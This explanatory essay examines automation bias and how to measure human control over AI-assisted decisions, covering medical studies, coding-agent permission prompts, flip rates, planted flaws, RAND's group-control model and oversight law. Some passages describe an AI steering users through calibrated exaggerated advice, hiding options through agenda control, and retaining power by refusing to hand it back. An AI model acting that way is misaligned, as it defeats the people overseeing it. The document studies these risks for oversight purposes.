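Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists dropped from 82% to 46%. These results show that many radiologists abandoned a judgment they could probably have made correctly without help. They don't establish how often radiologists make such errors at work, because a tool that was wrong this often would probably lose its users' trust in a real clinic.

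Doctors who use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, also accept some wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares doctors' answers before and after they saw an LLM's. Doctors switched 64% of the time when they were wrong and the LLM was right, and resisted the LLM's answer 65% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Their accuracy still improved overall, because the LLM corrected more mistakes than it caused.

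When doctors judged that at least one cited source supported the LLM's answer, they adopted 77% of the correct advice but resisted only 35% of the wrong advice. Without such support, they adopted 34% of the correct advice and resisted 92% of the wrong advice. These figures suggest that doctors became more willing to agree with the LLM without becoming better at spotting its errors. However, some doctors may have rated a source as supportive because they already found the answer convincing, so the citations may not have caused all of the difference.

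In a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, some doctors received LLM advice containing errors and others received error-free advice. All had training in AI and could ignore the advice. According to *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), from the Saudi university KAUST, accuracy was 14 percentage points lower among doctors given advice with errors. KAUST describes the comparison group as unassisted, but according to the trial's abstract, that group received error-free advice. The 14-point difference therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice, and the harm alone may be smaller.

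People may realise that an AI has changed their answer without knowing whether it helped. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, accuracy improved for 65 after they used AI and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. Unlike the analysts who rarely mentioned their agent, these students noticed the AI's influence, but this did not enable them to reject its bad advice.

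Evidence from a real clinic is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some doctors saw patients who had first used a chatbot. The diagnoses and treatment plans in their notes did not differ detectably from those of doctors whose patients had not used it, so the doctors probably weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the comparison doesn't show what they would have done if the chatbot had made a convincing mistake.

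### Approving a coding agent's actions

Coding agents ask for permission far more often than most other AI systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from an earlier figure of 93%, but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

The 97% figure is hard to interpret. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The figure also excludes actions that users have set to run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Users may reject a plan just because they want a different feature, but they have little reason to refuse a permission request unless it looks dangerous or irrelevant.

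Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one prompt asked them to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. Refusing 3% of requests at random would catch 3% of the dangerous ones, so the testers did better than chance but much worse than a careful reviewer. Developers may be more careful on their own computers, since the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automated check.

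Many developers admit to approving an AI agent's requests without looking closely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain greater access to the computer. So a developer who routinely approves requests to read files can still stop one that would delete something. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness, so software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

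Developers may also choose to check the agent's work at another stage. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved some type of action without close review. Reviewing the code afterwards can catch a bug but can't restore a deleted file or recall a password that the agent has sent elsewhere. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved actions without close review more often than other developers. They may use agents more, but knowing about the danger was not enough to make them careful.

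Even a developer who reads every prompt may not understand what she is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. The command looks routine, but its effects depend on the code inside the script, which the prompt doesn't show. In such cases the developer can refuse, but she has no good way to tell whether she should.

Approval rates that rise over time are just as hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30% in the earlier half of their reviews to 37% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from their first reviews to their latest. Over the same months, approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell.

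Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had got used to approving AI-written code. However, the agents received updates during the study, and Yu's team did not measure code quality directly. If the code improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more of it and would have found less to comment on.

### Whether expertise protects

Experts should be better able to reject a bad option because they know what a good one looks like, and a small study of brain scans supports this. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers who looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63% of cases unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable either way. Each experience group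 gave only 30 ratings per condition, so the study could have missed a moderate effect on the experts.

The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had much less protection, and in some cases the best readers may be harmed most. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers who used computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. The six most skilled readers became worse at finding difficult cancers when they used it. They may have searched less thoroughly where the software had marked nothing. A reader who knows what a healthy vessel looks like can dismiss a false mark, but when the software misses a cancer, no mark prompts her to examine that area.

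Expertise seems to help less when there is no such feature to check. The estate agents' valuations followed manipulated listing prices as closely as students' did, and the agents could not see a house's true value by looking at it. A listing price normally carries some information, so giving it some weight was reasonable. But in another study Requarth mentions, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence, and the number influenced them even though it had no bearing on the case.

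The estate agents denied that the price had influenced them, but the students admitted it, so a supervisor could have asked the students about the influence and corrected for it. An employer who relies on people to say when an AI has swayed them may therefore get less useful answers from experts than from beginners.

Hiring experience did not predict how people responded to the biased AI in the University of Washington experiment, though few participants were probably professional recruiters. Knowing about AI does not guarantee that people will reject its bad options either. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had been trained in AI, and Requarth cites a study in which people who knew more about AI were more confident about their results on law school admission questions but worse at judging how well they had done.

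### When deference is reasonable

A chooser who tries to catch every mistake may do worse than one who accepts everything, even though all this evidence treats accepting bad advice as a failure. Suppose an assistant answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and the furniture manager would get 70% right on her own. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on 34% of questions, and the assistant is right in about four-fifths of those disagreements. If she chose her own answer every time they disagreed, she would get 70% right, compared with 90% if she always accepted the assistant's answer.

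A user can be more accurate than the assistant only if she overrules it at the right times. Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time. If she corrects half of its mistakes and wrongly rejects 5% of its correct answers, she gains 5 percentage points and loses 4.5. If the assistant improves to 95% and she keeps the same habits, she gains 2.5 points and loses 4.75, so she would do better to accept everything. As AI systems become more accurate, people have to be more selective for their rejections to improve the results.

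Many people do not reliably separate good options from bad ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice. Their actual choices would have been right only 64% of the time, even if every rejection of wrong advice had led to the right answer.

Doctors can also lose accuracy by relying too little on an AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared doctors who had access to an LLM with doctors who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 doctors, those with the LLM had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The cases were written descriptions, which suit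 an LLM better than a patient who leaves out a symptom. Still, most doctors would have done better on these cases by deferring to the LLM more, and newer models are more capable.

The same reasoning applies to permission prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its test, while the human testers stopped 13.6%. A developer who wants to keep her files safe could sensibly leave routine approvals to the check, since she would be more likely to get what she wanted even though she made fewer decisions herself.

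This argument for deferring to the AI holds only when there is a right answer, such as whether a scan shows an aneurysm or whether a command deletes the files. Someone can then check the AI's answers against the facts, and if the AI proves more accurate than the chooser, she has a reason to trust it next time.

When a choice depends on values, an AI's record of accuracy can settle only part of it. An AI may predict better than any doctor how many months a treatment would add to a patient's life, but the patient still has to decide whether those months are worth the side effects. If she declines a treatment the AI recommends, no later test could show that she chose wrongly. Likewise, in the hiring experiment, a better forecast of job performance could not have settled which of four equally qualified men deserved an interview.

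People sometimes defer on questions of value, for example to a spouse or an old friend, and they can have good reason to when the other person shares or understands what they care about. Accurate forecasts don't show that an AI assistant does. The manager could test her assistant by asking it about dilemmas she has already thought through. She should do this early, because AI suggestions can shift people's opinions. If she and the assistant agree after a year of working together, it may be because she has adopted its views.

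Most real decisions mix the two kinds of question. The manager could check the assistant's past forecasts against last year's accounts. If they were accurate, she could reasonably accept its estimate of how much closing the depot would save. But accurate forecasts would give her no reason to accept its conclusion that the saving justifies ending next-day delivery in two towns.

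## How to measure the chooser's share in a decision

Suppose the furniture company has 200 managers who all use the assistant, and head office wants to know how far their decisions are their own. Simply asking them is unreliable because people often don't know or don't say, as with the analysts in Anthropic's trial and the estate agents in The Transmitter's example. A better questionnaire would ask for something head office can check. Turner recommends being able to explain, before signing an analysis, how its conclusions might change under the alternatives. A manager who can't do this probably didn't compare the plans closely, though one who can may still have taken whichever plan the assistant favoured.

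The number of approvals is also a poor measure of the chooser's share. If the assistant asks a manager to approve the depot closure and then the transfer of each of 20 vans, the log will record 21 human decisions, although the first settled the other 20. Checking that a human was in the loop doesn't help either, because a manager who never reads the proposals would pass the same check as one who studies each of them.

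Counting who made which decisions is more informative but has a similar problem. Miller (2026), in *Anthropic's Report on Claude Code Highlights Human-AI Collaboration in Coding*, takes Anthropic's finding that users made about 70% of planning decisions as a sign that human direction is still essential. But the count doesn't show how many of those plans would have been different with another user, or with an agent that had argued for something else.

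To measure causal influence, researchers have to change an input and see whether the outcome changes.

### Flip rate

The most direct method is to switch which option the assistant leans towards. Let *a* be the share of managers who choose the depot plan when the assistant leans towards it, and *b* the share who choose it when the assistant leans towards the delivery charge. The flip rate is *a* − *b*.

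If a fair coin sets the lean, half the managers get each version. The follow rate is then the average of *a* and 1 − *b*, which works out as

follow rate = (1 + flip rate) / 2.

A flip rate of 72 points therefore gives a follow rate of 86%, the two figures that Herdağdelen and colleagues report for their analysts.

The formula holds even if most managers already prefer one plan. Suppose 98% choose the depot plan when the assistant recommends it, and 26% choose it when the assistant recommends the charge. The flip rate is 72 points, and the follow rate is the average of 98% and 74%, or 86%. If the assistant had recommended the depot plan to everyone, head office would have seen a follow rate of 98% and could not have known that about a quarter of managers would have chosen that plan even against the assistant's advice.

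The flip rate also limits how many managers can have chosen a plan because the lean favored it. This assumes that each manager would respond to each lean in a fixed way. Some would choose whichever plan the lean favored, some would choose whichever it didn't, and the rest would choose the same plan regardless. The flip rate is the share in the first group minus the share in the second. With a flip rate of 72 points, the first group must include at least 72% of the managers, and it can't exceed the follow rate of 86%. So between 72% and 86% of the managers followed the lean and would have chosen the other plan if the coin had landed the other way.

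Another way to express the result is in *bits*. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If every manager followed the lean, anyone who saw her choice could work out how the coin had landed, so the choice would carry one full bit about the lean. If the lean had no effect, her choice would carry none. When both leans are equally effective and the follow rate is *f*, the amount is

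1 + *f* log₂ *f* + (1 − *f*) log₂ (1 − *f*).

| Flip rate | Follow rate | Information about the choice that comes from the lean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 0 bits |
| 20 points | 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 50 points | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 72 points | 86% | 0.42 bits |
| 100 points | 100% | 1 bit |

At 72 points, the lean accounts for 0.42 of the 1 bit in a choice between two options. The other 0.58 bits include everything else that affects the choice, which can be chance as well as the person's judgment. A manager who follows the assistant 72% of the time and tosses a coin the rest of the time would also have a follow rate of 86%, and her 0.58 bits would come entirely from the coin. The 0.42 bits, in turn, are not proof that people gave up their judgment, since some of them may have weighed the AI's arguments and found them convincing.

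To find the manager's own part, head office would have to vary her input too. For instance, it could run an exercise in which half the managers get a note, which the assistant doesn't see, explaining that the smaller depot serves the company's most profitable customers. These invented results show the share who choose to close it:

| | No note | Note about profitable customers |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant leans towards closing the depot | 98% | 74% |
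| Assistant leans towards the delivery charge | 26% | 2% |

Changing the assistant's lean moves the result by 72 points, while changing what the managers know moves it by 24. A test like this comes close to Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control, because it checks whether people respond to a good reason when they have one.

Flip rates depend on how close the options are. Most people would resist a lean towards an obviously terrible plan, so a company could get a low flip rate by testing its managers only on easy questions. It could also get one by measuring only the last step, such as the analysts' final recommendation, after earlier leans have shaped the result.

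Measuring one person's flip rate also takes many decisions. An analyst who ignored the agent would match all four of its analytical leans one time in 16 by luck. Even after 100 decisions, a manager with a follow rate of 86% would have a flip rate of 72 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points.

Finally, because both versions of the assistant offer the same plans, the flip rate doesn't measure the effect of leaving a plan out. If neither version includes the plan to reduce returned goods, the flip rate can be zero even though the assistant determines which plans the managers choose from.

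### The limits that the option set imposes

Choosing one of *n* options conveys at most log₂ *n* bits, which is 1 bit for two options, 1.58 for three and 2 for four. If the manager can also reject all three plans, she has four answers and can convey up to 2 bits. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so a short typed instruction can convey far more information than a click.

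The manager reaches 1.58 bits only if, over many such decisions, she picks each of the three positions equally often. If she picks the plan marked "recommended" 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, each click conveys about 0.57 bits. The maximum is also misleading when the plans are nearly identical. She can still convey 1.58 bits by choosing among three versions of the same closure, but her choice decides nothing important.

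The option set also limits how likely she is to get an unusual plan. Suppose the assistant writes each plan independently, and a particular plan has probability *p* of appearing each time. The chance that it appears at least once among *n* plans is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

which is never more than *np*. So even a manager who would always choose that plan can make it at most *n* times as likely as it would be if she took a single suggestion. If the assistant suggests reducing returns 1% of the time, the plan appears in 2.97% of sets of three. She would need a set of 69 plans to have an even chance of seeing it. If the assistant never suggests it, a longer list won't help.

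In practice, assistants usually write their options together and try to make them different, which can make an unlikely option much more likely to appear. Suppose an assistant suggests closing the depot 90% of the time and reducing returns 1% of the time. If it suggests the closure first and can't repeat it, the chance that its second plan is to reduce returns rises from 1% to 10%, because reducing returns accounts for 1 of the remaining 10 percentage points.

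A third limit concerns all the possible results at once. Imagine two records, one of the plans the assistant would write if it offered one at a time and the other of the plans the manager picks from sets of *n*. Statisticians measure how far the second departs from the first with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. It is zero if the plans are equally common in both records, and it grows as her picks favour plans that the assistant would rarely offer first. If she takes the best of *n* independent plans, the divergence is at most

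ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The natural logarithm, ln, gives the answer in units called *nats*, each equal to about 1.44 bits.

| Plans offered | Most that her click can convey | Most that choosing the best can shift the results |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.62 bits |
| 10 | 3.32 bits | 2.02 bits |
| 100 | 6.64 bits | 5.22 bits |

The last column is lower because a click can carry information without changing what kind of plan gets chosen. If the manager picked one of the three positions at random, each click would carry 1.58 bits, but her plans would be just like the assistant's single suggestions. Even when she chooses carefully, the best of three plans is often an ordinary one.

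The calculation assumes that she ranks all possible plans in one fixed order and takes the highest-ranked plan in each set. If she is inconsistent, the shift is smaller. Head office would also get a misleadingly small figure if it pooled managers with opposite tastes, since the choices of one who prefers closures would partly offset the choices of one who avoids them.

All three limits apply to a single choice, and they loosen when she can ask for revisions. Picking one of three versions in each of five rounds conveys up to 7.9 bits. Revisions also make unusual plans more likely to appear if she can approach them in steps. Suppose the returns plan requires looking at customer behaviour and then noticing the returns, and the assistant has a 10% chance of coming up with each idea. A single plan has a 1% chance of containing both. If she instead chooses from three options for the first idea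 and then from three for the second, and recognises each idea when it appears, her chance of getting both is about 7.3%. Two rounds of three options can make a plan up to nine times as likely, while one round can make it up to three times as likely.

She can avoid these limits almost entirely by typing "find a way to reduce returned goods", because the assistant will then write such a plan nearly every time. But she has to think of that request herself, and the more she relies on the assistant for ideas, the less often she will.

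### Planted flaws

Flip rates are most useful when both options are reasonable. A company can test whether people reject bad proposals by deliberately including some. Pistillo and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggest this for the biggest decisions at AI companies, such as whether to release a model or start a large training run. They want companies to list the decisions they will always leave to people, and to report the share of deliberately flawed AI proposals for those decisions that people override. A low share would suggest that people approve whatever the agents propose.

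Rejecting a high share of flawed proposals isn't enough, because a person who rejects everything will catch every flaw. The score must therefore subtract the share of sound proposals she rejects. The careful reviewer described earlier, who rejected 90 of 100 flawed proposals and 10 of 1,900 sound ones, scores 90% minus 0.5%, or 89.5 points. The careless reviewer rejected 5% of both kinds and scores zero. This score is a kind of flip rate for quality, since it measures how much a reviewer's rejection rate changes when proposals go from sound to flawed.

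The same method works for some earlier experiments. In Yan's study of an AI assistant that overstepped its tasks, the people who approved actions one at a time score 54 points. The participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* score only 11.

American airports already test their security screeners by inserting fake weapons into live X-ray images. But Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate how much people catch in normal work, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. A company could also inflate its results by announcing a test week or planting only obvious flaws.

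Planting flaws is also harder when decisions are rare and important. An airport can show a screener hundreds of false weapons, but a company may release only a few major models a year. If its executives caught all ten planted flaws, they could still be missing about a quarter of such flaws in general (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The company also has to make sure nobody acts on a flawed proposal before the test ends. Rehearsals with invented proposals would be safer and allow more trials, but people might take them less seriously.

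Someone can catch every flaw and still let the AI decide which sound option wins.

### Weight of advice

Psychologists who study advice often ask people for an estimate, show them someone else's and then let them revise their own. The *weight of advice* is the fraction of the distance they move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose the manager expects the depot closure to save £100,000 a year. The assistant estimates £180,000, and she revises her figure to £140,000. She has moved her estimate by £40,000, half the original £80,000 gap, so the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had kept her estimate and 1 if she had adopted the assistant's.

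Unlike the flip rate, this measure can describe one person's response in a single decision. It works badly when the first estimate and the advice are close. If the assistant had advised £101,000 and she had settled on £105,000 after rereading the lease, the formula would give a weight of 5. If the first estimate and the advice are the same, the weight is undefined. Averages can also mislead, since a mean of 0.5 could come from managers who all moved halfway to the assistant's figure or from a group in which half adopted it and half ignored it.

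A high weight may also be sensible. Suppose the manager's estimates have a typical error (standard deviation) of £30,000 and the assistant's £10,000. If neither is biased and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate combination gives the assistant's estimates a weight of 30² / (30² + 10²), or 0.9. A manager who gave them a weight of 0.5 would look more independent, but her final estimates would be less accurate.

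An assistant that can predict how she responds to advice can also steer her to a target figure without her giving its advice a high weight. If her own estimate is £100,000 and she always moves halfway towards the advice, the assistant can get her to settle on £150,000 by advising £200,000. Her record will show a weight of 0.5, as it would if she had compromised with an honest adviser.

When the decision is a choice between options, researchers can compare preferences before and after advice, as Sabour, Liu and colleagues did in the experiment with hidden aims. According to Nonalgorithmic, advisers with a hidden aim made the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five to eight times as high. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 10% of people would otherwise prefer a worse option, multiplying the odds by five would raise that share to about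 36%, and multiplying them by eight would raise it to about 47%. The experiment also included a neutral adviser for comparison, without which the researchers could have mistaken ordinary second thoughts for the adviser's influence.

All these measures need a first judgment to compare with the final choice, and people often don't have one. Most analysts in Anthropic's trial had not expressed a view before they heard the agent's. Asking people to write down a first judgment solves this but may change the result, because they may then defend their answer. A company that wants good scores could also let its staff enter their "first" estimates after reading the AI's.

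### Decisive coalitions

So far the chooser has been one person, but boards and committees also use AI. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, propose measures for groups. Their work draws on *social choice theory*, the mathematics of how groups combine individual preferences into a decision.

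In this theory, a coalition is *decisive* if the group ranks one option above another whenever all the coalition's members do. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

Suppose the furniture company has three directors who decide by majority vote. Any two of them can carry a vote, so there are three minimal coalitions, all human. The company then gives two AI systems a vote each, and later replaces one director with a third AI system.

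| Board | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | All human | Mixed | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 directors | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 directors, 2 AI systems | 3 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 directors, 3 AI systems | 3 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

On the second board, the directors can still overrule the AI systems, but only if all three directors agree. On the third, the directors need at least one AI vote to win, while the AI systems can win without any of the directors' votes. The third board still has two human members, so it would satisfy a rule that only required a human presence.

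The changes to this board illustrate two of the three ways Moon and Boudreaux think people can lose collective control. AI systems can join the group that decides, and people can drop out of it. The third is agenda control, where an AI system has no vote but influences which options reach the people who vote. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three, because people wouldn't know about the options the AI left out.

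A simple count of votes doesn't measure agenda control. The furniture manager approves her own plans, so by that count she is a decisive coalition of one. This is accurate for the depot closure and the delivery charge, since both are on her list and she can choose either. But she can't choose the returns plan over the closure if only the assistant knows about the returns plan. For that pair, the smallest decisive coalition is the manager and the assistant together. To apply the model properly, head office would have to know which plans the assistant left out, and it usually lacks that information.

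Counting members can also understate a model's power when several members run on it. If both AI systems on the second board run on the same model and always vote alike, they need only one of the three directors to win, while a director without their support needs both of the others.

Moon and Boudreaux describe the end point of the process as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. This description also fits a firm whose owner decides everything, or a board that requires unanimity, so it matters who is in the coalition. They recommend tracking its human members over time and checking whether the organisation could still take decisions back. According to Boudreaux, it might not be able to because people have lost the skills, the AI systems are too costly to remove, or the systems are in control and would have to agree to hand power back.

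Boudreaux also suggests tracking over time how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions AI systems handle. Overrides should fall if the recommendations improve, so changes in the override rate are hard to interpret without planted flaws or some other check on quality. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

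### Comparing the measures

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | How much the AI's lean changes the choice | Options missing under both leans; whether people were persuaded or just went along | Test easy questions, or only the last step |
| Limits from the option set | The most that picking from a list can achieve | Whether the chooser uses that control; anything she types | Pad the list with near-duplicates |
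| Planted flaws | Whether people reject bad proposals and accept sound ones | Who settles choices between sound options | Plant obvious flaws, warn reviewers, or ignore wrongly rejected proposals |
| Weight of advice | How far one person moves towards the AI's view | Views the person never formed; how the AI framed the question | Record first estimates late, or give exaggerated advice |
| Decisive coalitions | Whose agreement a group needs to get its way | Influence without a vote, unless someone knows which options are missing | Call the AI an adviser, or keep people who always vote with it |

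None of these measures can show after the fact whether the manager herself decided to close the depot, because she made the choice only once, nobody randomised which plan the assistant recommended, and she didn't write down her view before reading the plans. Head office can still test the assistant by giving it her original request 100 times and counting how often it recommends the closure, then repeating the test with different facts about the depot. If it nearly always recommends closure whatever the facts are, its recommendation gave her little reason to choose that plan, though she may have had good reasons of her own.

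## What law and official policy accept as a human decision

Courts and regulators can't rerun a manager's decision with the AI assistant favoring a different option, so to tell whether a person made it, they check whether someone was present, had the authority to refuse, and was competent to judge. Sometimes they also check whether she influenced the result. Different laws require different combinations of these conditions, partly because the laws have different purposes.

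Few of these laws would apply to the depot closure, because it isn't a decision about a particular person, as each of the dismissals that follow is. Suppose the furniture manager has to dismiss six of the depot's 20 drivers. The assistant scores all 20 from their delivery records and customer complaints, and she signs letters dismissing the six with the lowest scores.

### Data protection law

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as losing a job. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can usually demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

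Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, companies could try to avoid it by hiring someone to click "approve". The EU's data protection authorities warned in 2018 guidance that companies can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result doesn't count. The manager's signature would therefore do little to help the company avoid Article 22 if she looked only at the scores.

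The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this reasoning in 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge those staff had. It regarded their part as little more than symbolic. A log with only a reviewer's name may therefore not be enough to satisfy a court.

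Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lenders made the decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

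The Court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. Only SCHUFA could explain the score, but it would have had no duty under Article 22 if the bank's formal decision alone had counted. In the economists' terms, the Court placed real authority in the scoring, one stage before the bank's approval. If the manager nearly always dismisses the lowest scorers, the company that supplies the scores may be making an automated decision too.

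The Court didn't specify how much a lender must rely on a score for that reliance to count as "strongly". Even if lenders usually follow the score, that can't show whether they rely on it enough, and the Court didn't ask them to show what they would have done with a different score.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop this change. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its own, White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing article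 applies in the meantime.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put the guidance's main idea into British law. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act lets companies automate more decisions than EU law does, provided they tell people about these decisions, offer human intervention and let people contest the results. British law therefore defines human involvement more explicitly than EU law but less often requires it before a decision is made.

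The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says in its AI guidance that reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation against other factors and have the authority to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The manager's company could gather evidence of her assessment by planting flaws, such as another driver's complaints in a practice file, and checking whether she notices.

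### The EU's AI Act

Data protection law looks at how a company reached a particular decision. The EU's AI Act is mostly about whether a system's design and the company's arrangements would let someone oversee it. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including many used to recruit, evaluate or dismiss workers. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, these systems must reach their users in a form that enables overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

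- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene or stop the system safely

The organisation that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

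These requirements overlap with Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, especially causal power and epistemic access. But the overseer only has to be able to do these things, so a system could meet Article 14 if the manager can override its scores but never does. Under data protection law, the fact that she never overrides them might count against her company.

Article 14 is unusual in naming a psychological bias, but being aware of a bias may not protect people from it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned people that their writing assistant was slanted, but the assistant still influenced them just as much. A training course on automation bias could therefore help a company comply without changing any of its decisions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective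 or when overseers recognise automation bias.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the system must be able to log who they were. If each reviewer catches half of all false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair will catch three-quarters. Their mistakes will probably overlap, though, because both see the same two similar faces and know that the system has matched them. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, although a false match in those areas can lead to an arrest.

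Under another provision, a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of decisions. The company that sells the system makes this judgment itself, but must document it and show the assessment to authorities if they ask. A tool that profiles individuals, such as the one that scores the drivers, can't use this exemption.

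Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for most listed uses in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed it. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply to listed uses such as employment and credit from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. By October only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared. The amendment also softened a separate duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI, so companies now need only take measures to support their learning.

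### Military judgment

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop for every attack. US officials say the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgment when they decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. An officer might therefore approve a mission for a weapon that later selects its own target. Tracing also allows the responsible human decision to come earlier.

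The directive covers weapons and sets no similar test for software that helps officers plan. The US Air Force tested such software in 2025 in a series of experiments called DASH, in which AI systems generated courses of action and officers remained responsible for choosing among them. In one experiment, the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while a human team took about 16 minutes to produce three. The general who described these results said that not all of the software's plans were workable. The Air Force later reported that in another experiment, 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people wrote.

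If those figures hold up in real operations, a commander will often get a better plan by choosing from the software's list, but the figures don't show how much officers' judgment affected the choice. The software can also produce more options than an officer has time to review. In one exercise, AI systems from two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour. That is about 300 per problem from each system, and an officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to review one system's solutions to a single problem. In practice, something has to filter the list first, and if that is also software, it will determine which options the officer can choose from.

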